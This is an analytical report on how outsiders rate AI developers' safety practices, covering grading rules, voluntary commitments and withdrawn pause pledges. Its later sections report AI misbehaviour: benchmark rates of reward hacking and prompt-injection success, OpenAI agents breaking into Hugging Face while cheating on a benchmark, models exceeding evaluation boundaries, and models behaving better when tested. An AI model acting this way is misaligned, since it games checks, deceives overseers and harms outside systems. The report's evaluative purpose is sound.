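Grading companies against each other currently gives very different results from grading them against a fixed standard. The highest-scoring safety framework in the assessment by Stelling and colleagues got 34 percent, which would be an A on a curve. They also calculated that a company would score 54 percent if it adopted every leading practice that any of its peers already follows. That is three times the median score, but it would still meet only about half of their standard.

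A relative grade is enough for the law firm if it has already decided to buy a model from one of these nine companies. An insurer needs the absolute grade, because the premium depends on how likely a disaster is, not on which developer is least likely to cause one. The absolute grade is also better for starting a race to the top, because relative grades would not rise if every developer doubled its testing.

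A demanding absolute standard has the disadvantage of crowding companies together at the bottom. Six of the nine companies in the index got a D+ or worse, and an F covers everything from 0 to just under 0.7. The numerical scores show differences that are lost in the letter grades. For example, xAI scored almost twice as high as Mistral.

An "absolute" grade also depends on whose ideal the grader uses. The institute's Safety Frameworks domain uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence, but the panel does the scoring. In December 2025, the same month Stelling and colleagues published their results, the panel gave the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ each. A C+ usually means a score well above 34 percent. The panel probably expected less than Stelling and colleagues, who took their ideal from established risk management, including in other industries.

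### Averages and weakest domains

Whether a rater should average at all depends on how the safeguards work together.

An average suits safeguards that can substitute for each other. Suppose a developer has two filters, and each independently blocks 90 percent of dangerous requests. Together they block 99 percent. If one filter deteriorates to 50 percent, the pair still blocks 95 percent, because the other filter blocks most of what the weaker one misses.

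Suppose a developer's tests identify 90 percent of its dangerous models, and its managers act on 90 percent of the warnings. The developer stops 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, of its dangerous models. If the managers ignore every warning, it stops none of them, however good the tests are, yet the two rates still average 45 percent. When every step has to work, the result can't be better than the weakest step, so the lowest grade is a more accurate summary than the average.

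The next table recomputes the published grades under three other rules. The first takes the lowest of the six domain grades. The second, labeled "safety chain," takes the lowest of Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks and Governance, which depend on each other in roughly this way: tests find a danger, the framework sets out the response, and somebody needs the authority to carry it out. The third keeps the average but caps it at one full letter above the lowest domain grade.

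| Developer | Published average | Lowest domain | Lowest in the safety chain | Capped average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | C- | C |
| Meta | D+ | F | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | D- | F | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | F | D- |
| xAI | F | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

Under the lowest-domain rule, Anthropic and OpenAI tie at D+, Google DeepMind gets a D and the other six fail. These are the companies' Existential Safety grades, since no company did worse in any other domain. The rule would therefore leave out the other 33 indicators and rate companies only on their plans and research for controlling future systems. That might be right for a reader who thinks loss of control outweighs everything else, but it would be a poor guide for the law firm, which mainly wants a model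 that won't leak client files.

A lowest-domain rule also gives companies odd incentives. Meta could raise its governance grade from D+ to A without changing its overall grade, so it would have a strong incentive to spend the money on its existential safety strategy instead. And because the overall grade depends on a single domain, it fully reflects any error or harshness in how that domain was graded.

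The rule seems better suited to the safety chain. There, it keeps the published order of the top four, separates OpenAI from Google DeepMind, and fails Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which disclosed almost nothing about testing for severe risks.

The cap currently changes only Meta's grade, because most companies score poorly in nearly every domain. It would matter more for a company with uneven grades. A developer with an A in five domains and an F in the sixth averages 3.33, a B+. The cap would lower that to a D, and a buyer would at least ask why. I would keep the domain grades under any of these rules, because a single letter still combines information that buyers need separately.

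In Gray Swan's December 2026 tests, for example, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the hardest model to hijack with malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, according to iAfrica. Attackers succeeded 2.3 percent of the time. But another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, exploited loopholes to score well in 62.8 percent of the scenarios that tested for this behavior. A law firm that feeds its opponents' documents into a model would care most about hidden instructions, so an average of the two results would mislead it.

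### Do raters agree?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), SaferAI's ratings and AI Lab Watch covered largely the same companies in July 2025, so they can be compared fairly. The table ranks the five companies that appear in all three.

| Developer | AI Safety Index | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 3 |
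| Google DeepMind | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Meta | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| xAI | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The three raters agreed on which company was better in seven of the ten possible pairs of the five companies. They all put Anthropic first. They disagreed on the order of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, of Google DeepMind and Meta, and of Meta and xAI.

Much of the disagreement between AI Lab Watch and SaferAI comes from measuring different things. AI Lab Watch put Google DeepMind ahead of OpenAI largely because it scored higher on safety research (56 percent against 37) and planning (26 percent against 0). SaferAI rated only frameworks, so its ratings left out Google DeepMind's research and Meta's weaknesses in other areas.

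Other assessments are harder to compare. In 2025, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored companies on the promises they had made to the White House in 2023, and ranked OpenAI first. In April 2026, UC Berkeley assessed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta against priority practices for managing risk. eWeek reports that the companies' practices matched the recommendations to varying degrees, but gives no ranking. Because the assessments differ in date and subject, a disagreement between any of them doesn't show that one is wrong.

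Ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct have the same problem, and researchers have studied it with far more data. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared six major ESG rating agencies in *Aggregate Confusion*. The correlations between the agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. A correlation of 1 would mean that two agencies' scores moved perfectly together, and 0 would mean that they had no linear relationship.

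The paper sorts the agencies' indicators into common categories and splits the disagreement into three parts. Differences in scope, where one agency rates something that another leaves out, such as lobbying, accounted for 38 percent of the disagreement. Differences in measurement, where agencies rate the same thing with different indicators, accounted for 56 percent. For example, one agency might judge labor practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases brought by workers. Differences in weights accounted for only 6 percent, which fits the small effect of reweighting AI Lab Watch's scores.

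Differences in scope probably explain more of the disagreement in ratings of AI developers than in ESG ratings, because raters of AI developers have chosen such different subjects. But one set of graders gave 34 percent and another gave a C+ on the same SaferAI indicators, which suggests that raters who agreed on scope would still differ in how they measure each practice. Raters who want more consistent results should therefore focus more on agreeing what counts as evidence for each practice than on the weights.

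Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also found a "rater effect," in which an agency's overall view of a company seems to influence the marks it gives in individual categories. Safety panels could easily have the same problem. A reviewer who trusts Anthropic may read a vague passage in its framework more generously than the same passage in xAI's.

### Expert judgment or a fixed rubric

A fixed rubric limits this kind of bias by making graders answer small, specific questions. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) divides decision-making into four criteria, each worth a quarter of the score.

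| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner for each key risk | 25% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 75% |
| Management risk committee that meets regularly | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Protocol for go/no-go decisions | 75% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 10% |
| Procedure for escalating incidents | 75% | 50% | 0% | 10% | 75% |
| Decision-making score | 44% | 28% | 13% | 30% | 40% |

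Decision-making counts for a quarter of risk governance, which counts for a quarter of the total, so each of its four criteria is worth 1/64 of the total, or about 1.6 percent. Anthropic could calculate in advance that setting up a proper risk committee would raise its total by 1.6 points. It could also dispute a single mark without challenging the whole grade. Stelling and colleagues go further and explain all 780 of their scores, which rate twelve companies on 65 criteria each.

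But the same table shows how a rubric can mislead. xAI scores 12 points higher than OpenAI because it does well on naming risk owners and escalating incidents, even though it has almost no protocol for deciding whether to release a model. Those strengths matter little if nobody can block a release. The 2026 panel criticized xAI on this point and called its danger thresholds "effectively non-binding".

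Experts can also compare a company's policy with its record. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticizing Meta. A rubric that covered only the policy would have missed this. Reviewers can also respond to events nobody foresaw when writing the criteria, such as several companies weakening their pledges to pause within a short period.

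The drawback is that outsiders can't check the reasoning. The Future of Life Institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether seven reviewers agreed on a C or gave grades ranging from A to F. A company that gets a C also can't work out which improvement would earn it a B. Confidentiality may make academics franker about powerful companies, but the institute could publish the range of grades in each domain without revealing who gave them.

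For a rating that buyers and insurers rely on, the rater should apply the rubric before the panel adjusts any grades. The rubric could produce a provisional grade for each domain, which the panel could then raise or lower by at most one step, say from C to C+, if it published its reason. For a larger change, the rater would have to amend the rubric and apply the new version to every company. For example, the rater would respond to xAI's missing release protocol by capping the decision-making score of any developer without one.

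## Rating voluntary commitments

A rater can score whether a developer made a voluntary commitment, how strong the commitment is, and whether the developer kept it. Each needs its own score, because a developer can do well on one and badly on another.

Suppose a developer promises that outside experts will test every major model for three weeks before release. It then releases four major models. Two get three weeks of testing, one gets four days, and one gets no outside testing. The developer scores 100 percent for making the promise and 50 percent for keeping it. A rater might give the promise 75 percent for strength, since it sets the length of the tests and covers every major model but leaves open who picks the testers and what they may publish.

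If the developer had written only that it "may consider" outside testing "as appropriate", and had tested the same four models in the same way, the promise's strength would drop to perhaps 10 percent. The score for keeping it would rise to 100, because nothing the developer did could break it.

| | Firm wording | "May consider" wording |
|---|---|---|
| Made | 100% | 100% |
| Strength | 75% | 10% |
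| Kept | 50% | 100% |
| Average of the three | 75% | 70% |
| Strength × kept | 38% | 10% |

A rating that counted only kept promises would rank the vague wording first, and averaging the three scores would rank the two wordings almost equally. Multiplying a promise's strength by the share of the time it is kept works better, because a developer then gains little from a promise too vague to break and nothing from one it always breaks. Signing a commitment earns no points by itself.

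The testing itself belongs under the indicators of conduct, where both versions score the same. A promise adds to this because the law firm can use it to judge what to expect of the next model, which no outsider has seen yet.

Existing raters sometimes reward companies for signing commitments. Four of the nine companies in the 2026 AI Safety Index have no safety framework, but the Future of Life Institute reports that they still gained some credit in that domain for signing relevant commitments, though one reviewer dismissed those commitments as generic. For two of the four, Mistral and Z.ai, credit for signing rewards a promise they broke. Stelling and colleagues list both (Z.ai under its former name, Zhipu AI) among six companies that committed to publishing a framework in connection with the 2024 Seoul summit and hadn't done so.

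LCFI, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, was stricter in an earlier rating of company policies. It gave Google DeepMind 75 percent overall but took points off because the company had not published a policy on scaling up models and was "currently preparing" one.

### The 2023 promises to the White House

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt to score whether companies kept their promises. Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies signed eight commitments, which ranged from attacking their own models to find weaknesses to researching the risks AI poses to society. The paper divides these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage from the original text. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, using only what the companies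 had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. Vague wording in the commitments caused much of the disagreement.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13 percent.

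The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places and averaged 74 percent, against 41 percent for the other ten companies. Part of that lead comes from membership itself, because companies get credit on one indicator for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks. Seven companies passed that indicator, most of them because they were in the Frontier Model Forum.

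Companies scored lowest on securing their model weights. The paper's summary gives an average of 17 percent for this commitment, but its tables give 23. The whole gap comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company, which scores zero in the text and full marks in the tables. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven without publishing evidence. It might also have good reason to withhold security details, since a detailed account of who can access the weights would help a thief. But Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company met each of the security indicators without revealing its defences, so the others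 could probably disclose more.

A lack of public information suggests a broken promise more strongly for some commitments than for others. Eight companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws in their AI systems. A reward scheme works only if people know about it, so a company that had one would probably advertise it. Salesforce runs a reward scheme but doesn't say that it covers its AI systems, so it got no point.

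A perfect score can also mean little. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking audio and images or otherwise marking their origin, but many of them made no models that produce either. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers chose to credit constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them.

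A rater could make a company's silence more informative by sorting indicators into three groups: met, contradicted by the evidence, and undisclosed. Suppose a company has shown that it meets 15 of 30 indicators, the evidence contradicts it on 3, and it has said nothing about the other 12. Its true score lies between 50 and 90 percent. If the rater ranks companies by the lower figure and prints the upper one beside it, the company has a reason to disclose more, and readers can see how much of its low score is due to silence.

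Even a full score wouldn't show that a commitment changed what the company did. OpenAI might have tested its models just as much without signing the White House commitments. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after signing, what they did for each commitment, so that outsiders can distinguish new work from what the companies were already doing.

### How much the safety frameworks promise

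SaferAI's ratings measure the strength of promises, because Stelling and colleagues took the text of the 12 frameworks at face value. On each of their 65 weighted criteria, 0 percent means the framework doesn't mention the practice, 50 percent means a structured approach with important gaps, and 100 percent means an exemplary approach. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process.

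The scores on outside audits show how the scale works.

| Score | Company | What its framework commits it to |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | G42 | Yearly outside audits of compliance, and outside advice on its evaluations |
| 75% | Anthropic | Roughly yearly outside reviews of whether it followed its procedures, but not of the results |
| 50% | OpenAI | Outside checks of its security controls and safeguards, but no audit against the framework |
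| 25% | Cohere | Outside attempts to break into its systems |
| 10% | Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Possible use of outside experts, with no commitment to an independent audit |

Wording such as "may consider" lowers a score because outsiders can't use it to predict what the company will do, or to show afterwards that the company failed to do it. In August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" throughout its framework. It had committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but afterwards said only that it "may notify" them. Google DeepMind once set a danger threshold at AI that substantially speeds up AI research, for instance to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. In the next version, it dropped the figure and compared progress with "historical rates", leaving outsiders much less to check.

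Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied all of its peers' best practices would score 54 percent. It would gain most in governance, where it would score 75 percent, compared with the current median of 20. Board committees, risk officers and internal audits have existed in banking and aviation for decades, so AI companies mainly need to adopt them. In risk analysis, the combined best practices would score only 39 percent, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that good methods may not exist yet.

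Companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI got the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Those five could learn from the others, but Stelling and colleagues also suggest that the others may have scored well because a company under little pressure to keep its promises can more easily make ambitious ones. The rating of G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company that came third overall, is slightly awkward for another reason, since SaferAI helped write its framework.

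Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful to companies for improving their own risk management than to outsiders for holding them accountable. The wording often leaves companies discretion, which limits what a regulator can verify. Companies often promise to develop safeguards later, so nobody can judge in advance whether those will be good enough. Few companies state clearly in their frameworks who can overrule a decision to release a model. None of the 12 companies commits to letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

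The study measures whether a framework includes a process, not whether the process is good or whether the developer follows it. xAI shared the top score, 75 percent, for committing to publish its risk assessments, but released Grok 4 without a model card (also called a system card).

The scores also go out of date quickly. Stelling and colleagues assessed Anthropic's May 2025 framework, which the company has since replaced. SaferAI updated its public ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

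### Withdrawn promises

Anthropic's replacement framework removed the company's best-known promise. Anthropic had described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy matched each capability level with the safeguards it would require. If a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic was supposed to pause.

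The old policy already allowed an exception to the promise. Stelling and colleagues quote a passage saying that Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor lacked equivalent ones, on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, no longer commits the company to pausing on its own. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Version 3.0 puts Anthropic's commitments about competitors in an appendix and its recommendations for the whole industry in a separate chapter. It also provides for a safety roadmap and risk reports that outsiders review. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July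 8, has the same structure.

Anthropic (2026) said that more than two years of experience had taught it much about the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and that it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Stelling and colleagues contrast Anthropic's extensive public explanation of the change with the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind, which came without a clear justification. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. These views are compatible, since somebody who took a job at Anthropic because of the pause pledge has lost what they were promised even if the change was well explained.

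The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found similar retreats at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. They wrote that OpenAI's updated framework lets the company adjust its requirements depending on what competitors do, and that Google DeepMind has in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* cautions that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns, so "voided" is the judgment of a fairly strict panel. In Anthropic's case, though, Stelling and colleagues independently describe the same removal.

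The usual reason for such changes is competition. In its newer framework, Google DeepMind writes of balancing safety with innovation, and lets itself justify a release by how little risk it adds to that from competitors' models. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" enable a disaster. The Frontier Model Forum has argued that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. A careful developer could indeed lose customers to a careless one without making the world any safer. But if every company measures itself against the others, one company that lowers its standards gives all the others a justification for lowering theirs.

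According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. Each would require competitors in several countries to stop at the same time under verifiable terms. None specified what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide. On SaferAI's scale, these statements would probably earn 10 percent for strength.

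### Should withdrawal cost more than silence?

SaferAI's method scores only the commitments currently in force, so it treats a developer that withdrew a promise to pause the same as one that never made the promise.

The AI Safety Index leaves the question to its reviewers. One of them wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel still raised its grade for Anthropic's framework from a C+ in December 2025 to a B- in summer 2026, after the company had dropped the pledge. The reviewers liked the framework's detail, its accountable executive and its outside reviews, which may well justify the higher grade. But a reader who sees only the B- would not know that the company had withdrawn its most important promise.

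There is a good argument for treating the two developers alike. If withdrawing a promise is penalized, a cautious developer might promise nothing. Some withdrawals also correct mistakes, since a threshold written in 2023 may measure the wrong danger. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that frameworks typically include a procedure for updating them, so readers had some warning that the promises could change.

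The argument against giving credit for a pause pledge is that the pledge requires nothing of a developer until a model approaches the danger threshold. If developers can withdraw without penalty, they can receive credit until then and drop the pledge when it would start to restrict them.

A made-up example shows how large the penalty should be. Suppose a rating gives 10 points per edition for a strong pause pledge. The pledge costs nothing for three editions and then becomes expensive. A developer that keeps it earns points for another three editions, and one that withdraws it pays a penalty. If q is the chance that the developer keeps the pledge and P is the penalty, its expected total is

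30 + q × 30 − (1 − q) × P

An insincere developer always intends to withdraw, so q, its chance of keeping the pledge, is 0. A sincere but uncertain developer might have a 40 percent chance. A developer that never makes a pledge gets 0.

| Total penalty for withdrawal | Insincere developer | Sincere but uncertain developer |
|---|---|---|
| None | +30 | +42 |
| 30 points (all the credit earned so far) | 0 | +24 |
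| 90 points | −60 | −12 |

With no penalty, the insincere developer gains 30 points. With a penalty of 90, the sincere developer does better by making no promise, so the rating discourages the promises it was meant to encourage. A penalty equal to the credit already earned removes the insincere developer's gain and still leaves the sincere developer better off for having promised.

A developer that withdraws a promise should therefore score lower than one that never made it, but only until the deductions equal the credit it received for the promise. In the example, the rater would deduct 10 points in each of the next three editions. The deduction should apply to the score for promises and not to the scores for conduct, because having once made a pledge does not make the developer's current model more dangerous. The law firm could still use the lower score to judge how far to trust the developer's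 other promises.

A rating penalty won't keep a company to a pledge that has become very expensive. For example, a developer won't pause to avoid losing 30 points if the pause would cost it billions.

The rater also has to decide what counts as a withdrawal. A developer that replaces a promise with one of equal strength has withdrawn nothing. If the new promise is weaker, the developer should lose only the difference in credit. If it drops a threshold after a model has already crossed it, the rater should record a broken promise, not a revision. xAI came close to this in 2025. Its draft framework of February included specific thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July, exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final version in August contained no such thresholds. Calling this a broken promise would be harsh because the earlier document was a draft, but a rater that kept only the latest version of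 each framework would miss the change.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The new promises cover internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

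The law firm can't use the signatures to choose among the six companies, since all of them signed. All except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments, and their scores on those ranged from 50 percent for Nvidia to 83 percent for OpenAI.

The strength of the new promises depends on details that each company can decide. A promise to hire an external auditor could earn anything from 10 to 90 percent on SaferAI's scale, depending on how often the auditor comes and whether it examines the safeguards or only the paperwork. Wang and colleagues would also ask whether the promises suit the companies that made them, since they criticised the 2023 commitments for setting the same requirements for every signatory, including companies that largely don't develop models. Nvidia mainly sells chips, so a control over the release of new models covers much less of its business than of Anthropic's.

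Whether the companies keep their promises is a matter of evidence, and a press release from each company wouldn't be enough.

| Promise | What a company might offer | What would show that it kept the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | A statement that it has them | An outsider's test of whether the controls worked on named releases, with the failures listed |
| External auditor | The auditor's name | The auditor's fee, access and scope, and its conclusions in its own words |
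| Board committee | A list of members | A charter that lets the committee block a release, and a record of its meetings and of the releases it delayed |

A rater could give the companies the six months that Wang and colleagues suggest for such reports, until late March 2027. Until then, it should mark the promises as too recent to judge. After that, a company that has published nothing should get no credit for keeping its promises, with a note that the reason is missing information, not a known breach.

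Illinois's audit requirement takes effect in 2028. After that, a signatory subject to it should keep credit for its audit promise only if its auditor does more than the state requires, such as judging whether the safeguards work.

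## Which safety indicators outsiders can verify

A developer can support a claim about its safety practices with anything from a sentence in an interview to a report by an auditor who has read the developer's contracts and logs. The table below ranks five kinds of evidence, using as an example the claim that outside experts tested a model for three weeks before release.

| Evidence | Example | What it can show | What it can't show |
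|---|---|---|---|
| Bare statement | An executive mentions outside testing in an interview | That the company is willing to make the claim in public | Whether the claim is true |
| Published document | The system card names the testers and summarizes their results | Exactly what the company claims, so that others can contradict it | Whether the testers had three weeks or four days |
| Statement checked by someone the developer chose | A nonprofit sees the unredacted results under a confidentiality agreement | That the claim survived a look at some inside evidence | Anything outside the agreed scope |
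| Test that outsiders can repeat | Researchers attack the released model and publish their method | How the model behaves, whatever its developer claims | How the developer tested it, or what its unreleased models do |
| Audit with inside access | An auditor reads the testers' contract and interviews staff | Whether the practice took place as described | Whatever the auditor didn't look for or may not publish |

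The order is only rough. Outsiders can run a repeatable test without trusting the developer, but the test can't confirm that the three weeks of testing happened. An audit can, but only if the developer gives the auditor access. A rater should therefore rely on repeatable tests for claims about how a model behaves and on audits for claims about what the company does.

### What published documents can establish

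*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a rater can check using documents. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, which cover how a company built its main model, the model itself and its use after release. Each indicator comes with notes on what satisfies it and an example of a good answer, so anyone who doubts a score can look up the same document. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024.

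The index changed in 2025, so that drop doesn't mean that companies became nearly a third less open. The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same 100 indicators, but Wan and colleagues rewrote them for 2025. They combined questions about a model's basic properties into fewer indicators, so a company that once earned five points for five basic facts might now earn one point for all of them. They also added more demanding indicators. For example, companies now have to name the five largest sources of each kind of training data and report how far the training data overlap with the tests of the model's abilities. No company reported this overlap adequately.

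The companies and the evidence also changed between 2024 and 2025. Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI joined the index. In 2024, all 14 companies submitted reports about themselves, which disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company and accounted for much of that year's rise from 37 to 58. In 2025, the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including the three with the lowest scores.

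Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI 14, while Amazon lost only 2. New questions alone probably wouldn't affect companies so unequally.

The index is not presented as a measure of safety. Only about a quarter of its indicators concern risks, safeguards or incidents, and others cover topics such as the water used in training. A developer could also be completely transparent about having no outside testers, just as several companies newly disclosed in 2024 that they used no human labor to create training data. Anthropic and DeepSeek were both in the index's middle group, which averaged 36, but the following summer the AI Safety Index gave Anthropic a C+ and DeepSeek an F.

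Such an index is mainly useful to safety raters for identifying claims to check. Wan and colleagues found that developers usually publish evaluations of their models' risks, but often with too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them.

### Testing the released model

Outsiders can test a released model without its developer's cooperation. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026, tests models this way on 17 benchmarks, which also cover manipulative design, wasteful use of computing and ideological bias.

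One benchmark measures reward hacking, the loophole-seeking on which Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so badly. According to iAfrica, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8 percent of the time across 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 percent, and xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 50.9 percent. With only 25 scenarios, the gap between the OpenAI and Anthropic models may not mean much, but Grok's far higher rate surely does.

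Another benchmark measures resistance to prompt injection, an attack that uses hidden instructions. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted it best, followed closely by Gemini 4 Carbon, against which attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.5 percent of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates of 64.7 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3 percent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

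Even the best of these results leaves a heavy user at substantial risk. Suppose 100 attackers each target a different task at the law firm, and each has a 2.3 percent chance of success, the rate for Argon. If the attacks are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 90 percent. In an earlier Gray Swan contest, 464 people launched more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model (Dziemian 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*).

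Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings, but it does business with the companies it compares. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers developers pre-release testing that they can cite in their model cards. Nvidia helped develop 12 of the tracker's benchmarks, and the paper on the prompt-injection contest, by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Despite these ties, Nvidia still ranked last on prompt injection. Gray Swan is also releasing the 12 new benchmarks, so skeptics can rerun at least those.

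The tracker rates models, and the contrast between Google's own models suggests that a model's behavior is an unreliable guide to its developer's practices. OpenAI had the lowest rate of reward hacking, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* explains that OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Those agents were running inside OpenAI, so a test of its released models couldn't have detected the problem.

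A good test result can't show whether the developer looked for the danger before release or was lucky. Some models may also recognize that they are being tested and behave better than usual. Test results are more useful to a company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers, because it can't count on the developer's filters and monitoring, so the safeguards built into the model matter more.

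### Testing with the developer's help

Outsiders need the developer's permission to test a model before its release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* says the company has voluntary agreements with two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI wrote in a survey response published by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it gave outside testers early and near-final versions of its o3 model. The UK institute's tests covered cyber and chemical risks, among others. A rater can ask such an institute to confirm that it tested a model, and that confirmation is much better evidence than the system card alone.

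For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had access to the final model, a version without guardrails and the model's raw written reasoning (METR, 2026). But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about the evaluation. Readers can be fairly sure that the evaluation took place and that METR had this access, but they can't tell whether OpenAI would have approved a more damaging post.

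Outside testing can also create risks. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two testing partners had found incidents in which models acted beyond the intended boundaries of a cyber evaluation. Some of these evaluations use models with deliberately lowered safeguards to find out what the models can do. A rater that rewards developers for the number of outside tests should therefore check that the tests are secure.

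Outsiders can also check a developer's account of its own risks. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. For an earlier review, METR also interviewed key employees. A reviewer with this kind of access can find a weak argument quite easily, but may never learn of a document that the company didn't mention.

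These reviews cover one company at a time, which makes comparison hard. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is more useful to a rater because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the same exercise over the same month. It examined the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

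### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Anthropic has since come much closer to keeping its promise.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that this access roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged information and details of how its models are built. OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on November 16. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with two of those evaluators' terms at OpenAI.

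| Evaluator | People and time | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Risks, incidents and company practices | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessors | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models work against their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, data, records and staff | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
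| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, documents and researchers | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

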